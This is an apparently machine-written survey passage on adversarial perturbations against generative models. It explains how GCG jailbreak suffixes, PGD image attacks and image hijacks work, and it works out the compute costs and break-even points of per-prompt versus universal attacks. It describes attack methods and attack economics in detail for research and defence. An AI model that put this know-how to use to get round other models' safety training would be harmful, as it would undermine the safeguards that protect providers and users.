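# Scalability limits of per-prompt and per-image adversarial perturbations against generative models

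## Adversarial inputs made for one case and for many

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model produce an output its developer did not intend. In a photograph, it can be a faint pattern of pixel changes that a viewer would overlook. In a text prompt, it is usually an adversarial suffix, a short, mostly unreadable string found by automated search and added to the end of the prompt. Research on such inputs began with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and now extends to generative models, which write text or make images.

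Per-instance optimisation, which some papers call "sample-wise", computes a new perturbation for each prompt or image. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and then adds it to many different inputs. This reduces the computation per input, but the perturbation may have no effect on inputs that weren't used to make it. Some attackers instead train a learned generator, a model that produces perturbations quickly, without a search for each input. Researchers compare the computation these methods require by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer carries out.

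### From a prompt or a picture to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and writes text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most open models of this kind share. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of numbers, and a small projection network converts those numbers into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes these vectors as part of its context, as it does with text.

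Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Developers gradually add random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps, each guided by the text prompt. As Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) explain in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed representation, the latent, which an encoder computes from the image and a decoder turns back into pixels. To edit an existing photograph, the model starts from that photograph's latent with noise added, instead of pure noise. Every edit therefore passes through the encoder, and a perturbation that misleads the encoder corrupts every later step.

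A language model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly and reproduces the toxicity of that text. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. This training also makes refusal the most probable continuation of a harmful request. A compliant answer still has some probability, however small, and an attacker can search for an input that raises it.

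### The two objectives

Both kinds of attack are optimisation problems, and they differ in one sum. For a single input $x$, per-instance optimisation looks for

$$\delta^{*}(x)=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_f(x\oplus\delta,\;y)$$

For a set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, universal optimisation looks for

$$\delta^{*}_{\text{univ}}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_f(x_i\oplus\delta,\;y_i)$$

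Here $f$ is the model, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $n$ is the number of inputs in the set. The perturbed input is $x\oplus\delta$, where $\delta$ is added to the pixel values of an image or appended to text as a suffix. The attacker's chosen output is $y$, or $y_i$ where each input has its own. The loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model comes closer to producing that output. For a language model it is normally $-\log p_f(y\mid x\oplus\delta)$, where $p_f$ is the probability the model gives to the whole token sequence $y$. The operator $\arg\min$ gives the $\delta$ that minimizes the expression after it.

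The set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations defines the perturbation budget. For images, the budget is usually $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, which means no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A budget of 8/255, for instance, allows a change of up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For text, the budget is normally the length of the suffix. How much the budget matters depends on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who types into the chatbot and doesn't need stealth, from a malicious third party, who plants data for an honest user's assistant to read and may have to keep it inconspicuous.

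An attacker seeking a universal perturbation cannot compute the true objective directly. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines that objective as an average over all natural images and a family of unknown commercial models. Its attack instead minimises an average over a small set of sample images and a few public image encoders, so its success depends on how well these represent the rest.

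With perfect optimisation, one shared perturbation could never beat $n$ separate ones on the inputs in the set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_f(x_i\oplus\delta,y_i)\ \le\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_f(x_i\oplus\delta,y_i)$$

The left side of the inequality allows a different $\delta$ for every input and the right side allows only one, so in theory a universal perturbation should be weaker. But this assumes ideal searches, and real searches stop early or get stuck. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues attacked the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat both ways. When each harmful request had its own suffix, the attack worked on 56% of 100 requests. A single suffix made for 25 requests together worked on 88% of those 25. The two test sets differ in size, but the gap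 is wide enough to show that the inequality does not reliably predict which attack works better in practice.

### Moving pixels and swapping tokens

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would reduce the loss, and how strongly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that reduces the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget (the "projection"), computes a new gradient and repeats. For a universal perturbation, the attacker averages the loss over several inputs before each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points within the budget around the same image. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, which the researchers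 took as a sign that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested small classifiers, but PGD has remained the standard method for images.

Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and nothing lies between two entries. Text also allows fewer possible inputs in the same number of token positions. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model in which a small picture takes up 32 token positions. The picture can take about $10^{362507}$ different values, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of ten thousand words allow at most $10^{128}$ combinations. Their text attack with the same goal and number of iterations needed roughly twelve times the computation of the image attack.

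Early searches over tokens did badly against safety-trained models. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the better of two existing methods got the open chatbot Vicuna to produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. The same methods also failed on test cases they built to guarantee a working input that brute force could find, so the low success rate on Vicuna might equally mean that the searches were weak or that the model was robust.

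Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published a month later, starts with an arbitrary suffix and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would lower the loss most. This estimate is unreliable because it treats a jump between tokens as a small step. GCG therefore draws a random sample from the promising single-token replacements, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, keeps the best one and starts the next round. The method requires a lot of computation because it runs the model many times per round.

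The chosen output $y$ in GCG is only the opening of an answer, a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. After such an opening, the model tends to go on and supply the content. This choice also makes a universal version possible, because an affirmative opening can be written for any request, whereas a full answer would fit only one. The universal version optimises a single suffix for several requests by summing their gradients and losses. It starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start.

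### New inputs and new models

A perturbation's universality is how well it works on inputs it was not optimised on, with the model held fixed, and its transferability is how well it works on models it was not optimised on. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in this sense, but usage elsewhere is looser, and "transfer" sometimes covers both.

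Transferability matters because PGD and GCG need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Companies rarely give this for their commercial models, so outsiders have only black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs. Attackers commonly get around this by optimising against a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then trying the result on the victim model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an early method of doing this. The attacker chooses the response that the victim should give to an image, then perturbs the image until public encoders place the image and the response close together.

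The table below compares the two properties. Its figures are attack success rates, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The judge of success may be a person, another model or a simple text match.

| | Model used in the optimisation | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Input used in the optimisation | Plain success. Zou and colleagues: 88% of 25 requests, one suffix, Llama-2 | Transferability. Lu and colleagues: 93.0% for a per-image attack, 85.5% for a universal one, GPT-4o |
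| New input | Universality. Same suffix: 84% of 100 other requests | Both at once. Same two attacks: 3.3% and 61.7% |

The numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row, because the left column covers harmful text requests and the right column covers descriptions of pictures. On the images it was built for, the per-image attack transferred better than the universal one to GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, but its perturbations were almost useless on other photographs. An attack that transfers well to another model therefore may not work on other images. The experiment also used a lenient threshold, counting an attack as successful if a judge model rated the descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image as more than 0.3 similar on a scale up to 1. When Lu and colleagues instead required all three of the target's keywords to appear, the universal attack's success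 rate on new images was about 10%.

A perturbation made for one input can also work on others to varying degrees, so attacks do not divide cleanly into single-case and universal ones. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small open model, each optimized for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%, even though none had been optimized to work on more than one.

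### Jailbreaking, steering and spoiling

Success rates from different papers often measure different goals. The goal that gets the most attention is the jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Qi and colleagues optimised a single image to make a model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. When they paired the image with other kinds of harmful instructions, the model followed many of those too. "Universal" here means that the same image is used with different written requests.

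Other attacks change what a model says an image shows, for example by making it describe a photograph of a street as a cat. That output breaks no safety rule, so safety training doesn't prevent these attacks, which exploit a weakness in the vision encoder. Here "universal" means that one pattern works on many photographs. The term can also describe a single image that gets a model to answer many requests it would otherwise refuse, but such an image is not evidence that one pattern can change the descriptions of many photographs. A reported success rate for "universal image attacks" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which meaning applies.

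Some adversarial inputs fall between those made for one case and those made for many. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised images over a large set of ordinary user instructions, so that the effect would hold whatever the user typed. The attacks had four separate aims: making the model write a fixed string, leak the text of its conversation, ignore its safety training (the only jailbreak of the four), or state a falsehood as fact. For each aim, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with white-box access to LLaVA, an open vision-language model.

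An image's owner can also compute an adversarial perturbation to protect the image from use by a model. Salman and colleagues called this immunising a photograph. In their simpler method, PGD reduces the distance between the latent of the perturbed photograph and the latent of, for example, a plain grey image, while keeping the perturbation within the budget. An editing model then works from a latent close to that of the grey image and produces an unconvincing result. Glaze, a tool for artists, is designed to prevent imitation of their style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it selects a different artistic style, neither too near the artist's own nor too far from it, and shifts the work's features towards that style while keeping visible changes below a threshold.

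Protection is done image by image, since each owner has particular pictures to guard, and the perturbation must be small because the picture still has to look right. The owner also has to perturb the picture before anyone edits it and cannot adapt afterwards. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, point out that current editors shrink a large photograph before processing it, by a factor the owner does not know, and that earlier protections lose most of their effect as a result. They score protection by the distance between an edit of the protected photograph and the same edit of the unprotected one, which is not comparable to a jailbreak success rate.

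### A short history

Deliberate attacks on learning systems predate deep learning; by 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to messages to get past filters. In early work on deep networks, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found nearly invisible changes that worked for every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, the first sign of transferability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this vulnerability to the networks' largely linear behaviour and derived a fast way to make such images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) introduced single patterns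 that work on many images. The method went through a set of images, added the smallest extra change for each one the pattern did not yet fool the network on, and cut the result back to a size limit. One pattern changed the label of 93.7% of new images on one network. These classifiers are long out of use, and any change of label counted as success, which is far easier to achieve than a chosen output.

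Generative models became the main target in 2023. Between May and September of that year, researchers published the first methods for steering vision-language models, the jailbreak images of Qi and colleagues and of Carlini and colleagues, GCG, and image hijacks. Most of the reported percentages were measured on small open models of the time, such as Vicuna, Llama-2 and LLaVA, and are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but the underlying weakness has outlasted those models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks that steer LLaVA towards a chosen caption still succeed almost every time when the model uses its original vision encoder. An encoder hardened by earlier methods resists small perturbations but mostly fails at 8/255, while the paper's own training methods suppress the attacks.

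## The arithmetic of optimising each prompt or image separately

When each prompt or image is optimised separately, every new input takes about as much computation as the last. The size of the model, the length of the text and the number of times the search runs the model are enough to estimate the computation for one input.

### One step of a GCG search

A language model uses each of its parameters for about one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass, in which the model processes a text from input to output, therefore costs about

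$$C_{\text{fwd}}\approx 2NL$$

A forward pass through a language model takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens. This estimate leaves out the computation that compares tokens with one another, which is minor for short texts. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same factor of two for many common kinds of network layer.

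A gradient also requires a backward pass, which traces the loss back through the network. In 2021 Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out that this usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Almost every layer requires two calculations, each about as large as the layer's forward computation. One determines how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and the other how it depends on the layer's input.

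Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, applied these rules to jailbreak attacks. With one gradient and $B$ candidate suffixes to test, a GCG step costs roughly

$$C_{\text{step}}\approx (B+\beta)\cdot 2NL$$

where $\beta$ is the cost of the gradient, expressed in forward passes. The researchers set $\beta$ to 3: two for the backward pass, and one more for ranking possible replacements across the whole vocabulary. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a text of 100 tokens and 128 candidates, this gives

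$$C_{\text{fwd}}\approx 2\times(7\times10^{9})\times100=1.4\times10^{12}$$

$$C_{\text{step}}\approx(128+3)\times1.4\times10^{12}\approx1.83\times10^{14}$$

One step thus takes about 183 trillion FLOPs. Writing a 250-token reply with the same model takes 3.5 trillion, so one step uses as much computation as 52 replies. Testing candidates accounts for almost 98% of the step, so the exact estimate for the gradient hardly affects the total. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that setting $\beta$ to 2 or 4 changed the total by about 1% for large models. Doubling the number of candidates nearly doubles it.

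The length of the text matters just as much, because the model has to process the request, the suffix and the attacker's target answer to score each candidate. A short affirmative opening adds only a few tokens, but in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the target answers average 93 tokens and the requests 78. With a 20-token suffix, the total is about 190 tokens, nearly twice the length in the example.

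The attacker must also check whether the attack has worked. Ehghaghi and colleagues had a judge model with 8 billion parameters read each reply, along with instructions, at every step. Each reading covers about 2,000 tokens and takes about 32 trillion FLOPs, nine times as many as generating the reply. An attacker can avoid most of this computation by checking only occasionally.

### From one step to a thousand prompts

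A 500-step search takes about $9.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, as much compute as generating 26,000 replies. Searching for 1,000 prompts takes $9.2\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. The total grows linearly with the number of prompts because each search starts from scratch.

Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020 that many academic groups still use, can perform at most 312 trillion FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision. In measurements by Epoch AI, most neural networks reached 30% to 75% of a GPU's peak speed. At those rates, one search takes 7 to 16 minutes on a single A100, and 1,000 searches take four and a half to eleven days. A company or a well-funded group can easily afford this, but it constrains a student with one GPU or anyone who wants to attack a million prompts.

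These estimates agree reasonably well with measured times. In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran 500-step GCG searches with 64 candidates per step for 50 HarmBench requests, using two A100s. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts about two hours at peak speed. The runs on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B took 228 and 221 minutes, so the GPUs ran at a little over half their peak speed.

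The formula assumes that the model processes the request again for each candidate in a step, even though all the candidates follow the same request. Wang and colleagues instead stored the intermediate results for the request and reused them. The request makes up about 78 of the 190 tokens, so this should save around 40% of the work, and they measured a time saving of about 40%. Better software therefore shortens each search, but the total time still grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

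### The same estimate for an image

PGD on an image tests no candidates, so a step consists of one forward and one backward pass:

$$C_{\text{PGD}}\approx(1+\beta')\cdot 2NL,\qquad 1\le\beta'\le2$$

Here $\beta'$ is the compute needed for the backward pass alone. It is about 2 if the software computes all the usual gradients. But the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs only the gradients for the input, so skipping the weight gradients can halve the calculation and bring $\beta'$ close to 1.

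For a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and a picture, question and target answer that total 600 tokens, each step takes 17 to 25 trillion FLOPs. The GCG step above takes 7 to 11 times as many, even though its input is one-sixth as long. Qi and colleagues reported a similar factor, roughly twelve, for MiniGPT-4. Optimising 1,000 images for 500 steps each takes around $10^{19}$ FLOPs.

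The attacker may not need the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients only through the vision encoder. If the encoder has 300 million parameters, a plausible size for an open model, $N$ falls by a factor of 23 and each step takes about 1 trillion FLOPs.

Attacks meant for unknown models need more compute, which cancels part of this saving. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the leading methods take hundreds of steps and run several encoders forwards and backwards in each. With four encoders and 300 steps, an image would take about $1.3\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, and 1,000 images would take a single A100 between one and a half and four hours. Compute is therefore a much weaker obstacle to separate searches for images than for text. It becomes a serious one for very large collections, since a million images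 would occupy the same GPU for two to five months.

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, cite the overhead of separate searches on large datasets as their reason for developing a universal attack. *Beyond Random Starts* still searches separately for each image, but shortens the search by starting from a perturbation that already contains information about the image or the target, instead of the random noise that most searches start from.

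### Where a universal search breaks even

One complete search takes $c$ FLOPs, about $9.2\times10^{16}$ in the text example, so separate searches for $n$ prompts take $nc$. A universal search tests each candidate on all $m$ of its training prompts, so each step takes $m$ times as much compute. If it needs as many steps as a single search, it takes $mc$ in total. Ben-Tov and colleagues also equate one universal search with $m$ single searches. Each further prompt then takes only the compute to generate a reply and check whether the attack worked, which is less than a thousandth of a search. At equal success rates, the universal search takes less compute once the attacker has more than $m$ prompts.

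*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports about 64 A100-hours for separate GCG searches on 100 prompts and about 16 A100-hours for universal suffixes trained on 25 prompts. If both totals cover the same three models, the universal search used about as much compute as 25 separate searches, which matches the formula.

The success rates are rarely equal, however. Let $p$ be the success rate of separate searches and $q$ the success rate of the universal perturbation on new prompts. The cost per success is $c/p$ for separate searches and $mc/(nq)$ for the universal one. They are equal when

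$$n^{*}=m\,\frac{p}{q}$$

This example uses $m=25$ and invented success rates of $p=90\%$ and $q=40\%$. The break-even point is $25\times0.9/0.4=56.25$, so the universal attack needs less computation per success from the 57th prompt onwards. The table compares the two approaches as the number of prompts grows, with computation measured in units of one search.

| Prompts | Separate: total cost | Separate: expected successes | Separate: cost per success | Universal: total cost | Universal: expected successes | Universal: cost per success |
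|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 22.5 | 1.11 | 25 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 57 | 57 | 51.3 | 1.11 | 25 | 22.8 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1.11 | 25 | 400 | 0.06 |

At 1,000 prompts, the universal attack appears to need almost 18 times less optimisation per success. But it still fails on 600 of them, and using the same suffix on more prompts doesn't help with those 600. Optimisation per success is a good measure for an attacker who wants many harmful answers and doesn't care which, but for someone who needs the answer to one particular request, the universal suffix has a 60% chance of failing.

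An attacker can also combine the methods, trying the universal suffix on every prompt and running a separate search wherever it fails. This costs

$$mc+(1-q)\,nc$$

which is less than $nc$ once $n$ exceeds $m/q$, or 62.5 prompts in the example. For 1,000 prompts the total is 625 searches instead of 1,000, and the attacker reaches at least as many prompts as with separate searches alone. As $n$ grows, the saving approaches $q$, here 40%, but can never exceed it. For an attacker who wants the highest possible coverage, then, a universal suffix that works on 40% of prompts cuts the bill by less than half.

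These figures depend on the inputs. With the Llama-2 success rates from Zou and colleagues, 56% for separate suffixes and 84% for a shared one, the break-even would be 17 prompts. GCG also reduces the compute needed for the universal search by adding training prompts one at a time. If each of 25 stages took an equal share of the steps, the search would handle 13 prompts at a time on average and use as much compute as 13 single searches instead of 25. Early stopping can raise the break-even. In the illustration, it would rise from 57 prompts to 103 if successful separate searches ended halfway through on average and the universal search ran to the end.

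### What multiplies the bill

A single search covers one prompt or image, one desired output and one version of one model. An attacker might have 1,000 prompts and three target models, each with four updates a year that disable the old suffixes. The attacker would then need 12,000 separate searches a year, which would take about $1.1\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. A universal perturbation removes only some of these multipliers.

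| Multiplier | What a universal perturbation changes |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A universal suffix or jailbreak image replaces the full number of prompts with a fixed number of training prompts, but fails on some new ones. |
| Images | A pattern made for many photographs removes this multiplier, again with some failures. A universal text suffix has no bearing on it. |
| Desired outputs | An image pattern that aims at a particular description needs a new search for each description. A jailbreak suffix mostly avoids this, because an affirmative opening suits any request. |
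| Victim models | This multiplier remains unless the perturbation transfers. |
| Model updates | This multiplier remains unless the perturbation still works on the new version. |

The attack in *VisInject* (2026) only partly removes the need for separate optimisation. It optimises one image to make a model produce a chosen phrase however the user words the question, and it averages the loss over two to four models. The attacker does not have to repeat the optimisation for each wording or, to some extent, for each model, but a different phrase requires a new image. Averaging is done in the hope that the image will also work on other models, but each model in the average adds a forward and backward pass to every step.

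The remaining multipliers affect both kinds of attack equally. In the example, universal searches with 25 training prompts would take as much computation each year as 300 single searches, still 40 times less than the 12,000 separate ones. But the attacker has to repeat the universal search for every model and every update.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because the count does not depend on the GPU or on how well the software uses it. FLOPs also put different attacks on one scale, such as a gradient search and an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. Anyone who knows the hardware and the prices can convert FLOPs into energy, hours or money. They acknowledge that the count may not reflect practical limits such as memory bandwidth, delays and how well the work divides among machines.

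Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. When Wang and colleagues stored intermediate results in the ordinary way, the GCG runs on Vicuna-7B fell from 228 to 147 minutes, but peak memory rose from 30 to 100 gigabytes, more than a single A100 has. Several other attacks ran out of memory. The team's own version was equally fast and used about the same number of FLOPs, but needed only 27 gigabytes. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares hardware for running AI models by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOPs per second.

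A FLOP count also doesn't distinguish between work that can run in parallel and work that must run in sequence. A thousand separate searches are independent, so an attacker who rents 1,000 GPUs can finish them all in the time one search takes. A universal search can divide the candidates and training prompts of each step among several GPUs, but the GPUs must exchange results before the next step begins. An attacker who is short of time might therefore choose separate searches even when they require more FLOPs.

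An attacker usually doesn't know how many parameters a closed model has, so they can't calculate FLOPs and have to consider fees and usage limits instead. *The Trojan Example* (2025) puts the price of a prompt-rewriting attack at about two cents for up to five rounds on a commercial model, with each query to the victim costing about a third of a cent. A GCG-style search evaluates 64,000 candidates in 500 steps. If each evaluation were a query at that price, one prompt would cost about $230, or somewhat less if the attacker cut the replies short. At one query per second, the search would take almost 18 hours, and the provider could notice the pattern and close the account. The price, the time and the risk of detection are further reasons to run the search on a surrogate model.

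Which attack is best can depend on whether effort is measured in attempts or FLOPs. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyses attacks that try random variations of a prompt until one succeeds. An attacker with a limited number of attempts does best by using a new variation every time. An attacker with a limited number of FLOPs can do better by sampling several replies to the same variation, because the model has to process each new prompt before it can answer.

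The total also depends on which models it includes. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes an attack that generates a new picture for each attempt. One picture takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as all the text in the attempt, so an estimate based on the language models alone would leave out almost all of the computation.

FLOP counts leave out human labour. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that running gradient-based attacks correctly takes specialised knowledge. A person may also spend days writing a jailbreak by hand through trial and error, yet use almost no FLOPs.

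### Attacks that someone has already paid for

Most of the attacks in this literature have a fixed cost $F$ and a cost $v$ for each new input, so that $n$ inputs cost

$$F+nv$$

For separate searches, $F$ is zero and $v$ is all the computation a search takes. For a universal perturbation, $F$ is the computation for the universal search and $v$ is close to zero. A learned generator also has a low $v$, but its $F$ includes training and the searches that produce the training examples. Wang and colleagues argue that generators therefore only move the computation to this preparation stage. In their runs, making the training examples for the generator AmpleGCG took longer on every model than the GCG searches for the same number of requests.

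Results that report only $v$ can therefore understate the total computation an attack requires. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), for example, reports average time per prompt excluding one-time preprocessing and training, although it describes this additional work as minimal.

The extreme case is an attack that someone else has computed and published. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) count the FLOPs of every model used in an attack, including judges. They note that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. Two of the five attacks they compare, AutoDAN and PRS, start from prompts or suffixes that other people had prepared, so the measured totals leave out part of the compute. The researchers consider this a limited problem because developers are likely to patch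 widely known templates in newer models.

A comparison of two search methods should include the up-front work each one requires, because leaving it out favours the method with more preparation. An estimate of the work an attacker must do today should leave out whatever is already public and still works. By that measure, a published universal suffix takes less work than a new search even for the first prompt, so it has no break-even point.

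Researchers also disagree about how much protection a model gains when attacks require a lot of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that raising the compute required could protect a model as effectively as making attacks fail more often, because real attackers have limited budgets. Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS, an attack that tries random token changes, to two filters that reject unnatural text, one based on simple word statistics and the other on the language model itself. The attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against each filter, but the median compute was $5.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs with the simple filter and $2.3\times10^{17}$ with the other. They concluded that the language-model filter creates a false sense of security, because an evaluation with a fixed budget may end before it finds attacks that exist. At the GPU speeds given above, the higher figure amounts to between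 17 and 42 minutes on one A100, which is little for an attacker who wants a single answer but a heavy burden for researchers who test thousands of prompts on many models.

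## Why one perturbation can work on many inputs

Searching for one perturbation and reusing it saves computation only if it works on inputs that weren't used in the search. It isn't obvious that any perturbation should, because two photographs can differ in almost every pixel and a network's response to a small change depends on the rest of the picture. Some perturbations do work this way, and researchers first explained why in image classifiers, whose geometry is easier to measure. They later found a comparable mechanism inside language models.

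### Building a pattern image by image

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each universal perturbation $v$ from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection with 1,000 categories. Whenever a photograph $x_i$ still kept its label, they extended the pattern by the smallest change $\Delta v_i$ that would carry the photograph across the nearest boundary:

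$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_{r}\|r\|_2\ \ \text{such that}\ \ \hat{k}(x_i+v+r)\neq\hat{k}(x_i),\qquad v\leftarrow\mathcal{P}_{\xi}(v+\Delta v_i)$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and $\mathcal{P}_{\xi}$ cuts the pattern back to the size limit $\xi$. The algorithm went through the photographs several times and stopped once the pattern changed a large enough share of the labels. Nothing in the procedure prevents a step that helps with one photograph from undoing the effect on an earlier one. Even so, the finished patterns worked about as well on new photographs as on the original 10,000.

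Adding a single pattern to photographs changed 85% of the labels assigned by the classifier CaffeNet. Measured as a vector of pixel values, the pattern was about 4% as long as an average photograph. Random noise of the same length changed 10% of the labels, and it would have to be about ten times as long to change most of them. If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, no shared pattern could do much better than noise.

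The smallest change that alters an image's label is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented at that point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed this change for many photographs and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation. A random mixture of the 100 main directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new photographs. Noise changed far fewer labels, but the optimised pattern changed more than twice as many, so the shared orientation of the boundaries could only be part of the explanation.

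### Shared directions of curvature

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), by the same group, looks for the rest of the explanation in the shape of the decision boundaries. It proves one theorem for flat boundaries and one for curved boundaries. If the boundaries are flat and the directions they face span only $m$ dimensions, a perturbation about $\sqrt{m}$ times as long as the smallest one for a single image can change most labels, provided the attacker may either add or subtract it. Random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. In deep networks, however, $m$ is usually larger than the number of categories, so the length given by the theorem is much greater than the length needed in practice.

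Curvature allows shorter perturbations. A step parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image, a long enough step in the same direction does cross it, and a tighter bend requires a shorter step. The second theorem assumes that there are $m$ directions in which the boundaries near almost all images bend this way, with a curvature of at least $\kappa$. A single perturbation then exists that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of all images and whose length is at most

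$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}+\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

The unit of length is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, which the theorem assumes is the same for all images. For any given image, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the mixtures of these directions may lack the required curvature. The attacker chooses $\delta$, and a smaller value changes more labels but requires a longer perturbation.

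With the invented values $\kappa=0.25$, $m=50$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 3.4 and guarantees that at least 85% of labels change. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, random noise would need a length of around 55. The proof also gives a way to construct the perturbation, because random mixtures of the curved directions change the guaranteed share of labels on average.

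To check whether real networks meet the assumptions, the researchers tested LeNet, a small network, on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimated the curved directions from 100 images and mixed those directions at random, making each mixture one-fifth as long as the noise needed to change most labels. These mixtures changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the earlier algorithm changed with at least 2,000 training images. Mixtures of the directions that the boundaries face changed clearly fewer labels, which is good evidence for curvature over the flat model. The earlier algorithm does not use curvature, but the patterns it produced for LeNet and CaffeNet also lay along strongly curved directions.

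Curvature also explains why a network has many universal perturbations. When the researchers shuffled the training photographs, they got perturbations that hardly overlapped. Further training on perturbed photographs reduced the success rate of newly computed perturbations on one network only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the training did not reduce it further. According to the 2017 analysis, such training protects a network in some of the curved directions but leaves it vulnerable in others.

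### The pattern as a feature

A rival account is that a universal pattern contains features the network recognises, and that the photograph behaves like noise beside it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They gave the network VGG19 a photograph, a universal pattern optimised to produce the label "sea lion", and the two combined, then compared the raw scores the network gave every category before choosing a label. The scores for the combination correlated strongly with those for the pattern and hardly at all with those for the photograph. When they added moderate random noise to the photograph instead, its scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.91.

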